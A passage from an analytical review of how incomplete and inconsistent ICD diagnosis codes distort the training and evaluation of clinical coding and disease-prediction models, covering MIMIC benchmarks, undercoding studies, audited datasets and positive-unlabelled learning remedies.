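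This choice is reasonable if the aim is to test how well a model reads, but it makes the score hard to compare with others. If a model has an average F1 of 0.70 on 47 codes and zero on the other three, its macro F1 over all 50 is 0.66. Replacing those three with codes of average difficulty raises the macro F1 to 0.70 without any change to the model.

One remedy is to record which passage supports each code. *Code Like Humans* uses MDACE, the expert-coded set of MIMIC charts, because it records these passages. The paper describes MDACE as the only public dataset that addresses both the doubts about MIMIC's codes and the missing links between codes and text. MDACE also includes physicians' notes and radiology reports, so a model can read more of what a coder would have read.

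### Are human coders really that much better?

Gan and colleagues compare published figures for human coders with the results of models on MIMIC. The gap looks enormous:

| Measure | Human coders, UK hospitals | Models, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a completely correct code list | 54% and 67.5% | At most 1.1% |
| Share of codes correct | 83.2% (median of 32 studies) | 42% to 47% |

The 54% comes from 50 episodes of care in a study that Gan and colleagues do not name, and the 67.5% is a four-month average from one haematology department. The 1.1% is the best result from six models that Edin and colleagues retrained in 2023 on three versions of the MIMIC data. The lower right-hand figures are Jaccard scores for PLM-ICD, a 2022 model and the strongest of the six.

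The comparison judges human coders and models by different standards. In UK audits, a reviewer normally checks the coder's list against the record and can approve any code that the record supports. The models had to reproduce a single list that nobody had audited. If a model listed a condition that the hospital's coders had overlooked, it failed the exact-match test for that stay, though an auditor might have praised a human coder for the same addition.

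Longer code lists also lower measured accuracy when every code must match. MIMIC-IV stays have more than 12 diagnosis codes on average. If the UK episodes had four codes each, 54% accuracy on whole lists would mean each code was right about 86% of the time. At that rate, coders would get only 16% of 12-code lists completely right (0.54³).

The models also lacked part of the evidence. If one code in five has no support in the discharge summary, and these unsupported codes are spread evenly across stays, all 12 codes have support in only about 6% of stays (0.794¹²). The true figure would be higher if unsupported codes are concentrated in some stays, as they probably are. Still, a model that read every summary perfectly would fail the exact-match test most of the time unless it guessed the unsupported codes correctly.

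Human coders do not always reach 54% either. In the Malaysian audit described earlier, at most 19% of records had a completely correct list of codes, and coders at the Mexican border clinics rarely produced the same list when each assigned several codes.

Another problem with the table's second row, which Gan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the 32 studies behind the 83.2% defined accuracy in different ways. Some checked only the first three characters of a code, while most checked four. A Jaccard score is usually stricter than a simple percentage of correct codes because it penalizes both missing and extra codes.

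These objections make the size of the gap unreliable, but they do not remove it. When Gan and colleagues compared only the first three characters of each code, PLM-ICD's Jaccard score rose by just 8 to 9 points, to between 51% and 55%. Most of its disagreements with the recorded codes therefore involved a different category of disease or a code that appeared in only one of the two lists. Undercoding and missing evidence explain some of these disagreements, but the model's errors probably also explain many.

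Gan and colleagues conclude that the best models do not reach human accuracy on MIMIC, but they have no human results on MIMIC. *Read, Attend, and Code* did test hired coders on MIMIC, and its model easily outscored them. The results differ because Gan and colleagues judge human coders against auditors and models against a hospital's coders. *Read, Attend, and Code* judges both against the hospital's coders, whose habits the model had learned.

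A fair test would give coders and a model the same complete records. Auditors would then judge both lists of codes, including what each left out, without knowing which came from the model.

The exact-match figure of 1.1% has a practical use. Gan and colleagues point out that a single error means a coder must go back to the notes, so a model that rarely gets a whole list right saves little of that work. But if auditors would accept many of the lists that fail to match, the figure understates how often a model could work alone.

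The figures also predate today's language models, but a newer model does not necessarily score higher on MIMIC. In the coding-style experiments described earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had an average F1 of 48.8 on a sample of MIMIC-IV, with a basic prompt and no training on the hospital's codes. PLM-ICD's Jaccard score of 42% on the stays coded in ICD-10 implies an average F1 between 42 and 59. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but a model given no examples of the hospital's code lists is at a disadvantage on this test, however well it interprets the notes.

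Neither F1 nor Jaccard similarity depends on the order of the codes. If a model listed all four codes for the man with the broken hip but put the anaemia first, both scores would be a perfect 1.00. But the bill would be wrong, because the principal diagnosis determines the broad payment category. MIMIC includes the order of the codes, and Gan and colleagues recommend that researchers use it in their tests.

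### Scores that hide the rare codes

Many studies test models only on the 50 most common codes. Of the 25 studies that Gan and colleagues reviewed, 11 gave no results for the full set of codes. No stay in MIMIC-III has a code list that falls entirely within the top 50, and even the 800 most common codes cover the complete list for only about 20% of stays.

A model that does well on common codes may not do well on the rest. In the study that introduced a model called CAML, a simpler network beat it on the 50 most common codes, but CAML did better on the full set. A developer who tested only those 50 codes would have picked the weaker model for real use.

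When researchers do include rare codes, they often report the area under the ROC curve. For a given code, this is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen hospital stay with the code higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Because the measure does not depend on how common the code is, it is misleading for rare codes.

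Take two codes in a set of 10,000 stays, one common and one rare. In both cases, the model ranks 2% of the stays without the code above all the stays that have it:

| | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with the code | 5,000 | 10 |
| Stays without the code that rank above them | 100 | 200 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Precision when the model finds every case | 98% | 5% |
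| Average precision | 0.92 | 0.03 |

To find all ten cases of the rare code, a coder would have to review 210 suggestions, 200 of them false alarms. The area under the ROC curve can still be high because it is based on the false positive rate, which divides those 200 false alarms by the nearly 10,000 stays without the code. Precision is only about 5%, because it divides the ten real cases by all 210 suggestions.

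Published results show the same contrast. Gan and colleagues report that PLM-ICD's area under the ROC curve, averaged over all codes, was above 95% on all three versions of MIMIC, while its mean average precision was below 70%. Lovelace and colleagues also used their model to predict which patients would die in hospital after leaving intensive care, which happened in 4.2% of stays. The area under the ROC curve was 0.869, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision, was 0.332. That is still far better than guessing, which would give about 0.04.

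Gan and colleagues recommend that researchers report both measures, and they take the score below 70% as a sign that PLM-ICD's predictions are often incorrect. But average precision is much more sensitive to undercoding than the area under the ROC curve. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stays should have a code, coders listed it for a random 65 of them, and a perfect model ranks all 100 at the top. The 35 unrecorded cases count as false alarms, scattered among the correct ones. The area under the ROC curve would still be 0.998, but the average precision would be about 0.66.

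## What happens to models that predict illness from coded records?

If a coder leaves out a condition, a prediction model that uses only code lists cannot recover it from the notes. The model uses codes both as the patient's history and as the outcome to predict, and a missing code causes different errors in each use.

### One omission, two effects

Suppose a developer wants to predict heart failure from the previous five years of codes, and the training data includes the man with the broken hip. If his coder overlooked the diabetes, his history looks like that of a man without diabetes. If he then develops heart failure and nobody codes it, he appears in the training data as a patient who stayed well.

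A hypothetical group of 1,000 patients shows the effect of missing history codes on a larger scale. Of these patients, 200 have diabetes and a 20% risk of heart failure, while the other 800 have a 10% risk. Coders list the diabetes for a random half of the 200. The 900 patients without a diabetes code then include 100 diabetics, and their average risk is 11%. A model with no other information about these 900 patients predicts an 11% risk for each of them, which is little more than half the real risk of an uncoded diabetic. Diabetes also looks less dangerous than it is, because patients with the code have 1.8 times the risk of those without it, while diabetics have twice the risk of non-diabetics.

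In *Maternal Obesity Doubles the Risk of Preeclampsia and Eclampsia*, a study of Brazilian hospital records, women with an obesity code had 2.13 times the odds of these dangerous blood pressure disorders of pregnancy. The paper argues that the true link is probably stronger, since many obese women had no code. That follows if coders miss cases regardless of severity. But if they mainly record the most severe cases, the code comes to mean severe disease, and its link with later illness can look too strong.

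Missing outcome codes lower a model's predictions, as the noise equation showed. If coders list heart failure for only 60% of the patients who develop it, the model will predict a risk of about 12% when the real risk is 20%.

*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a guide for developers of hospital prediction models, warns that ICD codes are generally unsuitable for predicting acute events during a stay because they have no timestamps. For example, a model that uses data from a patient's fifth day to predict pneumonia may instead be detecting an infection that began on the second day.

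### How many cases do the codes miss?

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is one of the best-studied examples. Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, analysed a review of 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals. Physicians found 1,310 cases of severe sepsis from 2015 to 2017. When the sample was weighted to represent all the hospitals' patients, only 30.7% of severe sepsis cases had the code for severe sepsis.

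Many sepsis cases went uncoded because physicians had named sepsis in only half of the charts. Coders assigned the sepsis code to 56% of the cases in which physicians had named it and 5.5% of those in which they had not. *Sepsis in silico* explains that coders can miss sepsis when a physician writes "SIRS", an older term for the body's inflammatory response, or names only the infection.

The coded cases were also more often fatal. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, an earlier analysis of the same charts, put the share of coded cases at 34.4%. It found that 41.9% of patients with a severe sepsis code died in hospital, compared with 27.8% of all patients with severe sepsis. These figures imply that about 20% of patients with uncoded sepsis died, assuming the few wrongly coded patients died about as often as the others with a code. A model trained on the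 codes therefore learns mostly from the deadlier cases and counts many survivors as patients who never had sepsis.

The share of sepsis cases given a sepsis code varies widely between studies, partly because they define sepsis differently. In *Performance of bedside tools for predicting infection-related mortality*, only 27 of 347 sepsis admissions (7.8%) had a sepsis code. *Sensitivity of ICD coding for sepsis in children* reports 60% overall, with a rise from 53% in 2012 to 65% in 2015. That rise would make sepsis look almost a quarter more common in coded records even if the number of cases stayed the same.

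Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is even easier to miss. Sato, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients*, studied 7,374 operations at three Japanese hospitals. They used blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, to identify 663 cases. Physicians, who do the coding at these hospitals, had listed the condition for 35 patients. They were right about 27, so the records included only 4.1% of the 663 cases.

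Sato and colleagues point out that Japanese hospitals earn nothing extra for coding this complication, and that the kidneys often recover before the physician writes the discharge summary. They identified cases by a laboratory value, though, and some physicians may have judged a small rise in creatinine too minor to call a diagnosis. The Canadian study *Developing International Classification of Disease code definitions* used chart review and found a higher figure, with 44% of the cases that met clinical criteria having the code. But only 11 charts contained the condition, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 79%.

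Obesity is often missing from coded records, even though identifying it takes only a scale and a measuring tape. In *Validity and Predictors of Medical Claims Coding*, Kuti, Richard and colleagues (2026), from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim and the research firm Carelon, found 966,427 obese adults among 2.2 million insured Americans with a recorded body mass index (BMI). Only 39.4% of the obese adults had an obesity code within 60 days of the measurement. Within six months on either side, 54% did, so some of the missing codes were only late.

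In all three conditions, coders recorded severe cases more often than mild ones:

| Condition | Milder cases with the code | More severe cases with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Severe sepsis (Thomas-Rüddel and colleagues) | About 22% outside intensive care | About 35% in intensive care |
| Acute kidney injury after surgery (Sato and colleagues) | 1% at stage 1 | 13% at stages 2 and 3 |
| Obesity, within six months (Kuti and colleagues) | 44% with a BMI of 30 to 34.9 | 74% with a BMI of 40 or more |

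The codes that appear are mostly right. In the obesity data, 95.6% of the patients with a code within 60 days were obese. But 32% of the patients without a code were also obese, and a model trained on these codes would treat them as examples of people who are not obese.

### Training on codes or on blood tests

Training one model on codes and an identical one on expert-reviewed charts would most directly measure how much inconsistent coding harms a model. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison that used blood tests instead of charts. The data came from UK Biobank, where researchers tested every volunteer's blood at enrolment, whether or not a physician would have ordered a test.

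The study looked among 186,449 volunteers for people whose test results were in the range for diabetes, chronic kidney disease or anaemia but who had no record of the condition. A diagnosis code, a relevant prescription or the volunteer's own report counted as a record, so for these people the condition was missing from all three sources.

The researchers then trained models that combine many small decision trees, giving each the same information about people's background, use of healthcare and codes from the year before enrolment. They trained one version to predict who had a record of the disease and another to predict whose blood test was in the disease range. They then used each version to rank new people with no record of the disease, and counted how many cases the health service would find by testing the top 10%.

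| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the disease range without a record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of these with a record five years later | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found by the record-trained model | 26% | 23% | 29% |

Finding one case of anaemia took 11 tests with the model trained on blood tests, 15 with the model trained on records, and 33 with random testing. The model trained on records was therefore much better than random testing, but it missed more than a quarter of the cases that the model trained on blood tests would have found with the same number of tests.

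The two models in this comparison differed in their training groups as well as their labels. The record-trained model learned from everyone, while the other learned only from people without a record, the same kind of people it later had to rank. When Jeong and colleagues kept the training group the same and added people with disease-range blood tests to the recorded cases, the record-trained model found 8% to 20% fewer cases than this combined version, which is a cleaner estimate of the effect of the missing labels.

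A single blood test does not establish that someone has anaemia. Among people with anaemia-range results who still had no record of anaemia when the researchers retested them some years later, only 26% were still in that range. But borderline results do not explain the shortfall, because the shortfall grew to 48% when the researchers counted only people with clearly low haemoglobin.

Coders could not have prevented most of these gaps, because in many cases no physician had made the diagnosis. Some evidence was still in the medical record. Among these volunteers, only 38% of those with a low haemoglobin measured by a family practice in England or Wales had a diagnosis or an iron prescription within a year of the first low measurement.

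New codes often came late as well. Among people with a first record of diabetes in the year after enrolment, 48% already had diabetes-range blood sugar when they enrolled. When a model predicts one of these late diagnoses, it is scored as correctly forecasting a disease the patient already has. For anaemia, the tree-based model trained on diagnoses from the following five years was the best at predicting later diagnoses but the worst at identifying who was anaemic at the time.

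### Physicians' codes or software's codes

Nesterov and colleagues tested a different source of labels. Besides the Russian coding collection described earlier, they had 865,539 records of 164,527 patients who saw physicians in a large European city between 2017 and 2021. Each record contained the physician's codes and a written conclusion. They trained software on 3,000 expert-coded conclusions and used it to assign each record a second set of codes based on the physician's conclusion. To make the two sets comparable, they kept only the 3,546 codes that appeared in both.

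The researchers then trained the same language model twice, once on the physicians' codes and once on the software's. The model had to predict the codes for an appointment from the patient's complaints, test results and earlier appointments, without seeing the physician's conclusion for that day. They tested both versions on 494 appointments that medical experts had coded by hand. The version trained on physicians' codes peaked at a weighted F1 of about 0.2, and the one trained on the software's codes reached 0.48. Weighted F1 averages the scores for individual codes, giving common codes more weight.

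Nesterov and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians struggle to translate their diagnoses into codes and that automatic labels make better training data. However, the test favoured the software, because the experts labelled the 494 appointments by the same method that had produced the software's training data. They found every disease named in the conclusion and gave each one the most specific code. Physicians, by contrast, code in the middle of a clinic and may list only what the visit was about. On average, the physicians gave each patient three codes, the software five and the experts four.

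The experts may not have worked independently of software either. According to their guidelines, most disease names were already highlighted, with a suggested code that the experts could confirm by pressing "OK". The guidelines do not give the source of the suggestions. If a similar program produced them, the test labels would be further biased towards the software.

Shorter lists alone cannot explain a score as low as 0.2, since a physician who listed three of the experts' four codes and nothing else would have an F1 of 0.86. The physicians must also have chosen different codes, or chosen so inconsistently that the model could not learn their choices. Different choices would not be surprising, because the experts agreed with one another on only half of the exact codes.

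The paper does not report how well the physicians' own codes for the 494 appointments score against the experts' labels. A low score would suggest that the first model had learned a different way of coding, while a high score would suggest that something else went wrong in training.

The median F1 also rose for less frequent codes, from about 0.1 to 0.6. But the results only included codes that appeared at least 15 times in the test set (about 3% of the appointments), so the experiment provides little evidence about rare diseases.

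The software also introduced systematic errors. In tens of thousands of records, it replaced the code for a past heart attack, I25.2, with other codes. The most common replacement, used 29,639 times, was the code for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The model trained on the software's output did much worse on I25.2 than the model trained on physicians' codes. Losing this code from a medical history is serious because a past heart attack is a strong predictor of another.

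The task was also easier than forecasting a new illness. Half of the patients had at least 36 earlier records, and the model had access to the conclusions in them, so it could often predict correctly by repeating a chronic diagnosis. The experiment is good evidence that labels taken consistently from the text are easier to learn, but much weaker evidence that they make a model 28 points more accurate about what is wrong with the patient.

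### Models trained on whole medical histories

Newer models learn from everything in a person's coded history instead of a few chosen diagnoses. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next diagnosis instead of the next word. The model represents a person's history as a sequence of three-character ICD codes, each with the age at which it first appeared. It estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and the time until the next diagnosis.

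"Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers" describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.76 for the next diagnosis, after allowing for age and sex, and fell to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. A single blood sugar test predicted diabetes better than the model did.

The volunteers' diagnoses come from family practices, hospitals, disease and death registries, and questionnaires, but not every source covers every person or period. When a source is missing, a whole group of diagnoses is missing too. Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M had learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher on average for people who already had another hospital diagnosis. The predicted rate was eight times higher for septicaemia, which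 hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases.

These associations are partly real, because one serious illness often leads to another, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some are artefacts of incomplete data. They advise caution and suggest that such models may be useful for supplementing existing diagnostic methods, not replacing them.

National differences in coding are likely to cause a similar problem. In Scotland, for example, patients' short code lists make diabetes look half as common as in England. Delphi-2M's inputs are diagnoses, ages, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking, but not country, so it has no direct way to tell whether a patient's list is short because of Scottish coding or good health.

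Missing codes in Scottish records should have little effect on the model's average predictions. Only 7% of the volunteers are Scottish, so halving their recorded diabetes would lower the overall rate by less than 4%. The effect on predictions for a Scottish patient could be much larger, because missing codes make that patient's history look healthier. Family practice records can fill some of the gaps, but Clifton and colleagues note that these cover only about half of the volunteers, and for a limited period.

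They also found in earlier work that a condition that rarely leads to hospital admission can appear in hospital data many years after it appears in the family practice record. Delphi-2M learns from the age at which a disease is first recorded, so for volunteers without practice records it would learn that such diseases begin later than they do.

In a test against Scottish hospital codes, even a correct forecast of diabetes would look about twice too high.

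Delphi-2M transferred well to Denmark. Without retraining, its average area under the ROC curve was 0.67 for 1.9 million Danes, compared with 0.69 in a later period of the British data. Most of its ability to rank patients therefore cannot depend on quirks of British records. But the area under the curve measures only how well the model ranks patients, not whether its predicted rates were right.

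Developers still train models on the same data. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) describes a related model that learns from 1,127 of these first-occurrence codes by filling in hidden ones. Codes from the same source tend to appear together, which helps the model predict the hidden codes whether or not the diseases are related. The model has probably learned some of the same artefacts.

### Which patients have the most missing codes?

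Undercoding affects some people more than others, because people who see physicians more often get more tests and diagnoses. Among people with diabetes-range blood sugar in Jeong and colleagues' data, 99% of those tested in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of those not tested. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which information about the process of care predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did.

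A person who rarely sees a physician is likely to have a short medical record, and any illness they develop is likely to go uncoded. A model trained on many such people learns that an empty record predicts good health, and testing it against later codes will seem to confirm this.

Coding rates also differ by sex, race and insurance. Kuti and colleagues' percentages imply that about 57% of obese women and 51% of obese men had an obesity code within six months. The figures were about 60% for Black patients and 53% for White patients. They were about 62% in private Medicare plans and 52% in commercial insurance. Private Medicare plans have a financial reason to record more diagnoses. Most of the differences were modest after adjustment for other characteristics, and a patient's weight mattered far more.

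Differences between patients with and without a diagnosis code can reverse from one health system to another. Americans with an obesity code were older on average than those without one. In *Missed diagnosis*, a study of 200,000 overweight or obese members of a different health system, patients who received a diagnosis were younger than those who did not. A developer therefore cannot safely use rates from one system to correct the codes in another.

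Disadvantaged groups sometimes have more complete records. Among UK Biobank volunteers with anaemia-range blood tests, 57% of non-white people had a record of anaemia at enrolment, compared with 36% of white people. The figures were 45% in the most deprived fifth of volunteers and 34% in the least deprived fifth. Among those without a record, non-white and more deprived volunteers were also more likely to receive one within five years, and the severity of the anaemia did not explain the difference. Jeong and colleagues could not determine the cause. For diabetes, however, an adjusted analysis found that the condition took longer to be recorded in non-white people.

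The recording rates for anaemia were 57% for non-white people and 36% for white people. A model trained on these records that could tell the two groups apart would therefore give a white person about 63% of the risk score it gave a non-white person with the same real chance of anaemia.

The damage is clearest in the people a model misses. The model trained on records selected only 12% of men with unrecorded anaemia for testing, while the model trained on blood tests selected 23%. Among people under 55, the shares were 25% and 43%.

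The largest improvement was for diabetes, where training on blood tests raised the share of non-white cases found from 32% to 89%, with no change for white people. But the model did this by selecting 74% of all non-white people without a diabetes record. About 3% of those selected had diabetes-range results, hardly more than the 2.6% that testing all non-white people without a record would have found. Some of those results may also overstate the disease, because the test can read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

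## Can the labels be repaired?

The most direct repair is to have experts code the records again. Searle and colleagues estimated the time and money this would take for MIMIC-III. In their plan, two coders would each code all 52,726 discharge summaries, at five minutes and $3 per summary. The job would cost about $316,000 and take about 115 weeks if both worked 38 hours a week. A third coder would still have to settle the disagreements.

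The real cost would be higher because that estimate assumes five minutes per summary, or twelve an hour, and coders usually complete three or four records an hour. At four an hour and the same hourly pay, the work would take almost seven years and cost about $950,000. A large AI company could easily pay that, but it would get clean labels for only one Boston hospital, in a version of the ICD that American hospitals no longer use.

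Searle and colleagues built a cheaper "silver standard" with the software they had used to look for missing codes. The software confirmed about 43,000 of 433,000 recorded codes, or 10%. The other codes may be correct, because the software searched only the short list of discharge diagnoses, but a developer can't tell which of them to trust.

### Small sets of audited records

Researchers have therefore audited small samples. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, describe how professional coders recoded part of MIMIC-III. One team of two coded 302 hospital charts, and another team of two coded 52 charts under the rules for physicians' bills:

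1. The two coders on each team independently coded the same three charts and highlighted the passages that supported each code.
2. They reviewed their disagreements, and a supervisor decided any that remained.
3. They then coded the other charts from scratch in ICD-10, in batches of 50.
4. If the hospital had listed a code that they had not used, they could reread the chart to look for evidence of it.
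5. Software translated their codes into ICD-9, so that developers could compare them with the original ones.

*Code Like Humans* reports an agreement of 0.97 for the hospital charts, but that figure is for the three practice charts after the coders had settled their differences. Before that, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for the hospital charts and 0.24 for the physician-billing charts. Some of the disagreement was harmless, because the coders had highlighted similar evidence in different places. They also disagreed about symptoms and external causes, which some coders leave out because billing doesn't require them, and one of the physician-billing coders lacked experience.

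The hospital team confirmed only 2,370 of the 5,250 codes on the original MIMIC lists (45%) and added 1,044 others. The unconfirmed codes are not necessarily wrong. More than a third of the stays had no operative notes, so the coders couldn't confirm many procedures. If we exclude the procedure codes that Cheng and colleagues say went unconfirmed because of the missing notes, the confirmed share rises to about 55%. Coding guidelines had also changed since the original coding.

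Developers can easily misuse MDACE because its final code lists mix the hospital's unconfirmed codes with the confirmed ones. Only the confirmed codes have supporting passages, so anyone who wants audited labels must discard every code without a passage.

The set is also small. Its hospital charts contain 1,024 different ICD-10 codes, while the American catalogues have about 69,000 diagnosis codes and 82,000 procedure codes. The project took two months, and at that pace a team of two would need about 29 years to code all of MIMIC-III, although highlighting the evidence slowed the coders down.

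*Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (2022) describes a similar effort with outpatient notes and some MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Two coders worked independently, then resolved their disagreements with the help of a third, senior coder. Cheng and colleagues note that this dataset is not public.

Yuan and colleagues had two experts code 207 outpatient notes, with an arbitrator to settle disagreements. The notes are public. They used 67 for training, 20 for development and 120 for testing. Training Anthropic's small Haiku 3 model on the 67 notes raised its F1 on the test notes from 40.6 to 56.9. PLM-ICD, the older model trained on MIMIC's recorded codes, scored 24.8.

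The gain from 67 notes is surprising, because in the radiology study described earlier, a classifier trained on the audited notes alone scored only 8%. But that classifier had to learn every code from scratch, while Haiku had already learned many of them and mainly had to learn which ones these experts would list. The 16-point gain also depended on training Haiku to write each code followed by its description. When Yuan and colleagues trained it to write codes alone, its F1 fell from 32.7 to zero.

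The same experts coded the training and test notes, so some of the gain probably reflects their own coding habits. Auditors in the later coding-style study also rejected about a tenth of these codes. Still, the result suggests that a developer who starts with a capable language model may need far fewer audited notes than one who trains a model from scratch.

### Treating a missing code as unknown

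Other remedies keep the recorded codes and change how the model learns from them. Kumar and Lambert (2024) point out in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* that hospitals have no billing code for "does not have diabetes". An ordinary model still treats every missing code as a "no". Positive-unlabelled learning treats recorded codes as certain and missing codes as unknown.

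Let *e* be the share of true cases that coders record, and *p* the model's probability that the patient has the condition. The corrected penalty for one patient is:

- Code recorded: (1/*e*) × (−ln *p*) + (1 − 1/*e*) × (−ln(1 − *p*))
- Code missing: −ln(1 − *p*)

If coders record every case, *e* is 1 and this is the ordinary penalty. If they record 65% of cases, each recorded code counts as 1.54 "yes" answers and −0.54 "no" answers. The negative number cancels out the "no" answers from true cases that coders didn't record.

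In the earlier anaemia example, 60 of 100 similar patients were ill and coders recorded 39 of them, so the model learned a probability of 39%. With the correction, the 39 recorded codes count as 60 "yes" answers and −21 "no" answers. The 61 patients without the code count as 61 "no" answers, which brings the "no" total to 40. The penalty is therefore lowest at *p* = 0.60, the true share.

The negative term can also let the corrected penalty fall without limit if a model memorises its training data and pushes *p* towards 1 for every recorded case. Developers have to stop training early or restrict the formula to prevent this.

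A harder problem is finding *e*. The same 39 codes would appear if 60 patients were ill and coders recorded 65% of them, or if 39 were ill and coders recorded them all. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) lists three assumptions that researchers commonly make to get around this:

- Every patient without the code is healthy, which is the ordinary approach.
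- Ill and healthy patients look very different, so a program can first pick out people who are almost certainly healthy.
- Coders record a completely random sample of the true cases.

If recording is random and some patients are certain to have the disease, the recording rate *e* is easy to estimate from the highest scores of a model trained on the recorded codes. The model gives those patients a score of *e*, because even they have only that chance of getting the code.

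But coders don't record a random sample of cases. In the German sepsis charts, they coded about 35% of severe cases in intensive care and 22% elsewhere, or 31% overall. Suppose two patients, one in each setting, both have a 60% chance of severe sepsis. A correction based on the overall rate would estimate 68% for the patient in intensive care and 43% for the patient elsewhere. Both estimates would be higher than without the correction, but the lower one would still make the patient outside intensive care appear much less likely to have severe sepsis.

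*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) addresses this by letting *e* vary from patient to patient. This solves the mathematical problem without changing the form of the corrected penalty, but the developer now has to estimate many recording rates instead of one.

### Looking for uncoded sepsis

Vogel and Cordier (2025), in *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data*, searched for uncoded sepsis in Swiss hospital records from 2017 to 2019. They assumed that hospitals treat sepsis even when nobody codes it, so uncoded cases should have similar costs to coded ones for care such as laboratory tests and intensive care. Their sample included all 63,434 coded cases and 250,000 stays without a sepsis code.

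One of their methods uses "spies":

1. Hide 10% of the coded cases among the uncoded stays.
2. Train a model to separate the remaining coded cases from this mixture.
3. Find the lowest score that any spy receives, and treat uncoded stays below it as free of sepsis.
4. Train a second model on the coded cases and these sepsis-free stays, and use it to classify the rest.

Vogel and Cordier tried this with two kinds of model. They also tried AdaSampling, which trains a model repeatedly and tends to leave out stays that the previous round flagged as mislabelled.

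| Method | Coded cases it found | Coded cases among its top 10% of stays |
|---|---|---|
| Spies, with a simple probability model | 93% | 22% |
| Spies, with decision trees | 99.8% | 57% |
| AdaSampling | 89% | 83% |

Finding most of the coded cases proves little, as the first row shows. That model found 93% of them by flagging most of the hospital stays. Coded cases made up 22% of its top choices, compared with 20% of the whole sample, so it ranked patients hardly better than chance.

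Nobody had reviewed the Swiss charts, so Vogel and Cordier planned an outside check against studies based on record review, which had found 2.4 to 4.1 times as much sepsis as the codes showed. Vogel and Cordier asked whether adding the newly identified cases would raise the Swiss rate, 2.4% of stays, by a similar factor.

This check can rule out absurd results, but it can't show that the method chose the right patients. Labelling a random 5% of the uncoded stays as sepsis would raise the rate to about 7.3%, three times the original, and would pass the check.

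A better test used 12,241 stays with codes for an infection and a failing organ but no sepsis code. AdaSampling flagged 65% of them, compared with roughly 15% of all uncoded stays. So it seems to find patients who resemble sepsis cases, though some of the 12,241 stays may not have involved sepsis.

Vogel and Cordier argue that they can treat the recording as random because coders don't look at cost data when they assign diagnoses. This argument is the weakest part of the study, because severe illness both raises costs and makes a sepsis code more likely, whether or not coders see the bill. The coded Swiss cases cost three times as much on average as the uncoded stays. A model trained to find patients like the coded ones will probably miss the cheaper, milder cases that coders miss most often.

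### Looking for uncoded opioid addiction

Kumar and Lambert's method, PULSNAR, allows for uneven recording. It sorts the coded patients into groups of similar cases and assumes that recording is random only within each group. It then estimates how many uncoded patients belong to each group and adds up the results.

*Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Kumar, Moomtaheen and colleagues, 2025) applied positive unlabeled learning to claims data for 3.3 million insured Americans who had filled an opioid prescription. Only 1.35% had a code for opioid use disorder, but an estimated 5.08% had the condition, which would mean that about a quarter of cases were coded. The estimated share of cases coded ranged from 14% in Nebraska to 49% in Delaware.

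The overall estimate is close to the 2% to 5% that other studies have reported. But the claims contained no clinical notes, so Kumar and colleagues couldn't check whether the patients they identified were addicted. In a separate study of self-harm among US veterans, they confirmed cases by reading charts.

Relabelling hardly changed the prediction model's measured performance, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.969 to 0.971. Both scores excluded the newly identified patients, which made the comparison fair but also removed the cases that mattered most.

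The model may also have learned something unrelated to addiction. Kumar and colleagues used only the medical history before the first opioid-disorder code for coded patients, but the whole observation period for everyone else. A COVID-19 vaccination could therefore appear in the data for an uncoded patient but not for one coded in 2018.

The vaccine was among the model's most important features, and it lowered the predicted likelihood of addiction. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because more addiction went undetected during the pandemic, but the unequal lengths of patients' records seem a simpler explanation. If that explanation is right, the model rates some patients without a code as unlikely to have an addiction only because their records cover more years.

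If coders never record a certain kind of case, even a perfect version of PULSNAR couldn't estimate how many such patients exist, because it would have no coded examples from which to form a group.

### General methods for noisy labels

Machine-learning researchers have developed many other ways to train on faulty labels. Most work best when errors are random.

**Loss correction** applies the earlier noise equation when calculating the penalty, replacing the model's prediction *p* with (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*, where *a* is the rate of missed codes and *b* the rate of false ones. In the anaemia example, *a* is 0.35 and *b* is zero, so a prediction of 0.60 becomes 0.39, which matches the records. The model can then predict the true probability without being penalised for the coders' omissions. But the developer has to supply *a* and *b*, and the usual version assumes they are the same for every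 patient.

**Co-teaching** trains two models side by side. Each selects the examples with the lowest penalty and passes them to the other for training, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to learn. This assumption fails when coders make the same mistake regularly. In the earlier back pain example, coders wrongly add the symptom code to 70% of notes with a spinal diagnosis. A model that has learned this pattern gives the wrong labels a penalty of 0.36 and the correct ones a penalty of 1.20, so co-teaching would tend to discard the correct labels.

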